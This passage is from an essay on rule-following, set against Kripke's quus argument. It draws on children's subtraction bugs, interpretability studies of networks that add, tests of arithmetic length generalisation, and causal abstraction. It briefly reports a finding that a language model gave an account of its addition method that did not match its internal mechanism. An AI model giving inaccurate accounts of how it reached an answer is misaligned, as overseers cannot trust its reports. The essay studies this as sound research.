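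In a commentary published with the 2020 paper, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that resource-rationality doesn't restrict what can count as a limit on the mind. A theorist who can choose a new limit for each task may be able to make any behaviour look like the best available. In another commentary, Dobromir Rahnev argued that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes moved from using resource-rationality as a method to claiming that people really are resource-rational. If we revise our assumptions whenever people fall short of the best algorithm, finding assumptions that fit isn't evidence that people never fall short.

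If stopping after three steps is the best use of the brain's resources, the resulting bias is part of the algorithm and not a malfunction, but that doesn't show that the person values being 8 units too low. In a planner-reward pair, the bias would belong to the planner, and the reward would still be for reaching an accurate estimate with little effort. The theorist had to assume that reward before working out the best algorithm. That assumption is safe when an experimenter pays people for accuracy, but not when we are trying to discover what the smoker wants.

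The effect of wording on the smoker's choice could be resource-rational too. Restating all information in another form would take effort and usually make no difference. A doctor who talks about deaths may also be hinting at a danger, and if so, it is reasonable to respond to the wording. However, the choice of a cancer treatment is important enough to justify a few subtractions. A defender of the resource-rational explanation might reply that the habit of taking information as worded is worthwhile over a lifetime of smaller decisions, even if it serves the smoker badly this time.

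### One brain and two treatments

Imagine that the smoker is unconscious and a doctor must choose for them. The smoker has never discussed the treatments, but a complete description of their brain shows how they would respond to each description. The doctor would reach different conclusions on different views:

| View | The effect of the wording | What the doctor would extract |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | A failure of performance, if people reject it on reflection | A wish for the wording not to matter, but no choice of treatment |
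| Stein | Possibly part of the smoker's competence, and still irrational | The smoker's actual way of choosing, to judge by a separate standard |
| Bernheim and Rangel | A conflict between two choices | No ranking of the treatments, unless there is evidence against one choice |
| Infante and colleagues | Ordinary human psychology | Two preferences, each dependent on a description |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | A mistake, if the smoker would correct it | The choice the smoker would make after seeing the conflict |
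| Lieder and Griffiths | Possibly a shortcut that saves effort | Whatever the shortcut helps the smoker to achieve |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's method could identify a treatment if the smoker would settle on the same one however the doctor presented the conflict. If not, the doctor might try the last approach and ask what the smoker's shortcuts are meant to achieve. Suppose the answer is a longer life. More patients survive one year with radiation, but more survive five years with surgery, so the better treatment depends on how much the smoker cares about the later years. The smoker has always given those years little weight when buying cigarettes. If that impatience is one of their values, it favours radiation, but if it is another bias, the doctor should disregard it and may have to choose surgery.

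## Whether seeing the mechanism settles which rule it follows

The doctor has used the complete description of the smoker's brain only to predict what the smoker would say. The same description would show how the smoker reached each answer. If we could follow every step, perhaps we would see which rule the smoker was following and which steps were mistakes. Nobody can trace a decision through a living brain in that much detail. But researchers have tried to identify the procedures used by children learning to subtract, who write down their working, and by artificial neural networks, where we can read and change every internal value.

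### Borrowing from zero

In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began to describe children's systematic errors in arithmetic as "bugs". A bug is a small change to a correct procedure, such as a missing step. One common bug appears when a pupil has to borrow from a column that contains a zero. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, predicts that a pupil with this bug will answer 98 to 305 − 117:

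| Step | Usual method | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow for the units | 3 becomes 2, and 0 becomes 9 | 3 becomes 2, and 0 stays 0 |
| Units | 15 − 7 = 8 | 15 − 7 = 8 |
| Tens | 9 − 1 = 8 | Borrow again, so 2 becomes 1; 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Hundreds | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Answer | 188 | 98 |

The same pupil will get 315 − 117 right, because it doesn't require borrowing from a zero. A bug predicts every digit of a wrong answer as well as which problems a pupil will get wrong, so it is unlikely to fit a whole test by luck.

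Behaviour that looks random can turn out to follow such a rule. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was erratic. Whenever a column came to more than 9, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191. The units come to 13 and the hundreds to 17, so he wrote 1 for each, and he carried nothing into the tens or thousands. He did the same thing when multiplying, writing 4 for 8 times 6. One faulty step explained his errors in both kinds of problem, which is better evidence that he followed the rule than if it had explained only his addition.

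He also got 17 + 8 right, perhaps by counting up on his fingers, although his column rule would have given 11. So he had two methods that gave different answers. If he had noticed the conflict and taken back the column answer, we would have had some reason to say he was trying to add.

Burton wrote a program called Debuggy that looks for a set of bugs to match a pupil's answers on a test. VanLehn reports the results for two groups of pupils learning subtraction:

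| Diagnosis | 1,013 pupils | 134 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98 (10%) | 14 (10%) |
| Slips alone | 198 (20%) | 41 (31%) |
| One or more bugs | 340 (34%) | 35 (26%) |
| No diagnosis | 377 (37%) | 44 (33%) |

Most of the undiagnosed pupils made too many slips for the program to detect a pattern. Some changed from one bug to another during the test, and others behaved in ways that VanLehn found puzzling. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that such programs fail on about half of the children they analyse. VanLehn's figure is similar if we leave out the pupils who made no errors or only slips, since Debuggy failed on 377 of the remaining 717 in the larger group.

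A diagnosis also depends on which rules somebody has thought of. Debuggy could combine the bugs on its list but couldn't add new ones. After searching the children's tests thoroughly and extending the list to 103 bugs, VanLehn and two other analysts were confident that they had missed few. VanLehn then wrote another program, Sierra, to simulate how children learn subtraction from a series of lessons. To classify the errors Sierra produced, he added 44 bugs to the list. When he ran Debuggy on the children's tests again, six of the new bugs turned up, two of them seven times each.

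### Stable procedures and improvised repairs

Written workings give us more information than answers do, but they can still fit two algorithms. Suppose a pupil subtracting 86 from 503 turns the 3 into 13, the 0 into 10, the 5 into 4 and finally the 10 into 9. VanLehn gives two procedures that produce these marks in this order. In one, a pupil who needs to borrow from a column containing 0 first borrows for that column from the next one, by the same procedure. In the other, the pupil moves left, adding ten to each 0, until reaching a digit that isn't 0, then takes 1 from that digit and from each column on the way back.

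VanLehn chose between the two procedures by appealing to a theory of learning. He argued that pupils learn at most one new branch of a procedure in each lesson, and the version that moves left and then right needs two. But a pupil who reuses one instruction has to keep track of every borrowing they have started and not finished, while a pupil who moves left and then right only has to remember which column they started from. Someone who could see enough of a pupil's brain could therefore probably tell which procedure the pupil was using.

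Some bugs arise in a similar way. Teachers usually introduce borrowing with two-column problems, in which the column next to the units is also the leftmost one. A pupil who sees only these examples may conclude that you always borrow from the leftmost column, and so answer 166 to 365 − 109 instead of 256. VanLehn found this bug in six of 375 pupils who had bugs. The examples equally support always borrowing from the tens column, whichever column needs the ten, but to VanLehn's knowledge no pupil has done this. How children generalise evidently depends on something about the children as well as on the examples.

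However, the diagnoses are not very stable. VanLehn reports that bugs come and go over short periods, often without any teaching in between and sometimes during a single test. One bug may also replace another, which he calls bug migration. Brown and VanLehn predicted this in a 1980 theory, which proposed that a pupil who gets stuck partway through a procedure improvises a "repair", such as skipping the step or going back and trying another path. VanLehn says in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a study he published in 1982 confirmed the prediction. *Repair Theory*, an educational website's summary, quotes his later explanation that the underlying procedure is stable but incomplete, and that pupils who get stuck don't always choose the same repair.

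If that is right, a pupil who gets 305 − 117 wrong may be following a procedure that gives no instruction for borrowing from zero, rather than obeying a definite faulty rule or making a slip in applying a good one. Such a procedure differs from quus, which has a definite value for every pair of numbers. But a complete procedure in which the pupil picks a repair at random at that point would fit the same behaviour. To say that the pupil got stuck, we have to treat the choice of repair as outside the procedure.

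None of this settles whether a pupil with a stable bug is subtracting badly or correctly following another rule. VanLehn calls bugs a notation for systematic errors, not an explanation of them. He chose arithmetic partly because it means so little to young pupils, most of whom have only a vague idea of how written numbers represent quantities. For such a pupil, the standard that makes an answer a mistake may come from wanting to do what the teacher does. Researchers use the same standard when they describe a bug as a change to the correct procedure.

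### Networks that add

A neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections have numerical strengths, or weights, that training adjusts. Researchers can record what every unit does, alter any of them and run the network again from exactly the same state, none of which they can do with a pupil.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and his colleagues worked out how a small network added modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry. The same method works on a 12-hour clock, where 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock, the correct answer for 8 + 7. The network used several of these circles at once and chose the answer that best fitted them all. When the researchers removed the circles, the network could no longer do the task.

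Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and his colleagues found that other networks had learned the same task by a different method, and that some used more than one method at once. Looking inside the networks settled which algorithm each one used, which their answers alone would not have revealed. There was also little doubt about which function the networks computed, because addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible problems and one can check them all, which is impossible for ordinary addition.

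Language models seem to add less tidily. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) summarises research suggesting that these models often represent a number partly by its remainders, such as its last digit. It also cites Yaniv Nikankin and his colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many sets of units rather than with one general algorithm. One heuristic might favour answers of roughly the right size, and another answers with the right last digit.

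A model's account of its method may not match what happens inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing. Anyone who relied on the explanation to identify the mechanism would have attributed the wrong algorithm to the model.

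A model that uses heuristics may still be adding, since different algorithms can compute the same function. Its use of heuristics matters more for how it handles unfamiliar numbers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) compares a table of stored answers, a circuit that adds numbers up to a fixed length, and an algorithm that handles any length if it has enough working space. All three may give the same answers to every problem we set. But the table and the circuit must grow to cover longer numbers, whereas the algorithm's description stays the same. On Choi's definition, only a system that runs such an algorithm knows how to add.

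Seeing the mechanism is a real advantage. If we find a table that ends at 99, we know that it has no entry for 150. If we find a procedure that repeats the same steps in each column, we know what it would do with the next column. But we still have to idealise, as we did for people, to say that the machine's rule covers sums too long for its memory.

### A test based on quus

Barman and colleagues begin with Kripke's argument. They compare a language model's training text with a person's past uses of "plus", and argue that success on a limited set of tests doesn't show that the model has acquired a rule for untested cases. They therefore examined what happens when the rule stays the same but the problems get longer or the numbers change.

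In one set of experiments, they trained small and medium-sized models on sums up to a certain length and then gave them slightly longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right:

| Model and longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
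| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits, with column positions marked | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Occasional slips can't explain Lucie-7B's collapse. If the model slipped at a constant rate per column, one or two extra columns would have made hardly any difference. The model seems to have learned something that worked only for numbers of familiar lengths.

But the last row of the table complicates this. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B information about which column each digit was in, but nothing about carrying, and it got many of the longer sums right. Its earlier errors had come partly from misaligning the digits, as a pupil's might without squared paper. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate a model's ability to represent long numbers from its ability to add them.

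They also tried to recover the last digits of the two numbers, and of their sum, from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state just before it answered. After ordinary training, they could read the last digits of the two numbers 87% and 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 13% of the time, barely better than guessing. Extra training designed to improve how the model represented numbers raised the 13% to 85%. Yet the improved model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. Finding the right information inside a network evidently doesn't show that the network can use it in every case to which the rule applies.

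In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave ten existing models 214 word problems, each paired with a problem that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one pair, the first problem is about someone who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use it to work out what a laboratory earns if it makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

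Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they only had to answer the new problem, with 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to write and apply a formula, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 original problems. It got 181 of those 191 right with the usual numbers, but only 90 with the most demanding ones. If a person had the right formula but made a mistake in a long multiplication, we wouldn't ordinarily say they had failed to grasp the rule. Barman and colleagues count reliable application as part of following a rule, so they are less willing to separate competence from performance than we would be with a person.

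They also gave models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Independent slips at a constant rate per column could explain most of this decline, since they would reduce accuracy on the longer sums to about 48% (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%, although the same calculation gives 25%, so it seems to have had a further difficulty with the longer sums.

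Qwen3-32B answered 90 of the five-digit problems correctly, but it correctly wrote out the steps it had been told to follow in only 24 of them. Like the traced sum of 36 and 59, this suggests that we shouldn't infer the method from the answer.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Barman and colleagues accept that other training methods or tools could extend the range over which models add correctly. Their test is also finite, so a model that passed might still depart from addition at some greater length. A wrong answer counts as a failure only because the researchers, like a teacher with a pupil, supplied the standard by choosing tasks with independently specified answers.

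### Swapping one internal state

The last-digit experiment showed what information we can read from a network, but not whether the network uses it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which we change an internal state and see whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

Suppose we think that a network adds by the column method and that one of its internal states represents the carry from the units column. We run the network on 21 + 34, where nothing carries, and record that state. We then run it on 68 + 57 and replace the same state with the recorded one. If we are right, the network should now answer 115, as though there were nothing to carry. Likewise, putting the state from 68 + 57 into the run on 21 + 34 should make the network wrongly carry a 1 and answer 65.

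Seeing the mechanism can distinguish the column method from the no-carry rule, which a single answer can't. Two networks might both output 115 for 68 + 57. One works out the carry and then loses it, so restoring the lost state produces 125. The other never works out a carry, so there is no state to restore. We have learned something definite about how each network went wrong, if it did.

Like the strict reading of implementation, the strict definition of causal abstraction allows no lapses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their definition, a network matches an algorithm only if both give the same output for every input under consideration. A network that gives 115 for 68 + 57 even once therefore can't exactly match addition.

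Researchers measure how well an algorithm fits a network with a score called interchange-intervention accuracy. It is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 970 out of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, the score is 97%, so the algorithm fits well, though not perfectly. But we can't tell from the score whether to call the other 30 cases malfunctions or build them into the algorithm.

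### When the map does the work

A network may spread the carry over many units instead of keeping it in one. Researchers therefore look for a reversible map that translates the network's internal state into a new set of values, one or more of which represent the carry. They swap the values that represent the carry, then translate the result back into a state of the network. They usually require the map to be linear, so that each new value is a weighted sum of the units' activity, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

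Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow maps of any complexity, we can map any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different internal states, and that the network has internal states that would produce every possible output. Roughly, if an internal state still contains both numbers, a sufficiently complicated map can compute whether there is a carry. When the map translates the altered values back, it can also translate them into a state that makes the network give the required answer. We would then be wrongly crediting the network with arithmetic done by the map.

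Sutter and colleagues used untrained language models, whose weights were still random, and a task of completing sentences such as "After Ann and Bill went to the shop, Bill gave the change to", where the answer is "Ann". An untrained model can't do this, but with a powerful enough map the researchers achieved an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

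Allowing only linear maps would avoid this problem, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly. A linear map might therefore miss an algorithm that the network uses, while an unrestricted map might find one that it doesn't use. They conclude that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match.

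The test still has some use. Sutter and colleagues found that as training continued, a simpler map was enough to give a perfect score, as we would expect if training gradually built the algorithm into the network. We could also apply maps of the same complexity to an untrained network, and give little weight to a match we could have found there too. But these are reasons to prefer simple maps, so we again have to say what makes a map simple and how much weight to give simplicity.

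The same choice arises on a larger scale in Ku's program. The program requires the map to commute with the transitions, but a map can meet this requirement while doing much of the computation itself, so the program has to rely on compression to exclude such maps.

### The rivals that survive inspection

If we limit how a system's internal states may be mapped onto the steps of an algorithm, looking inside can rule out many rival rules. It can show that a network adds by combining angles instead of working column by column, that it has a table of answers instead of a general procedure, or that it worked out a carry and then lost it. Quus as Kripke defined it would be easy to exclude in most machines, because a machine that gave 5 for every sum involving a number above 56 would need a mechanism for doing so. These are ordinary questions about how a system works, and behaviour alone often doesn't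 settle them.

Inspecting a mechanism can't distinguish between rules that share it. A network that never works out a carry may be adding badly or following the no-carry rule well, and every swap will give the same result either way. Inspection also can't show whether a part has failed or the procedure includes that failure, or whether the machine is following addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers too long for the machine to store. To exclude these rivals, we need some standard other than the mechanism.

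Even the ordinary rivals are harder to rule out in a brain. Researchers can't record every cell in a living person's brain or replace one pattern of activity with another precisely recorded one. They also can't return a person to the same state and set the problem again. This matters because each answer may come from a slightly different procedure, as with the pupils whose bugs changed during a test. Better instruments could reduce these difficulties, but even a perfect one would only give us the kind of access we already have to networks.

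Suppose we had that access to the smoker. We could record the state that produces the wish to quit on Sunday evening and substitute it for the corresponding state on Monday morning. If the smoker then walked past the shop, we would know which state had caused them to buy cigarettes on other mornings. We could also put the Monday state into the Sunday brain and hear the smoker say they would rather go on smoking. Both swaps would change what the smoker did or said, but neither would tell us which state was the lapse.
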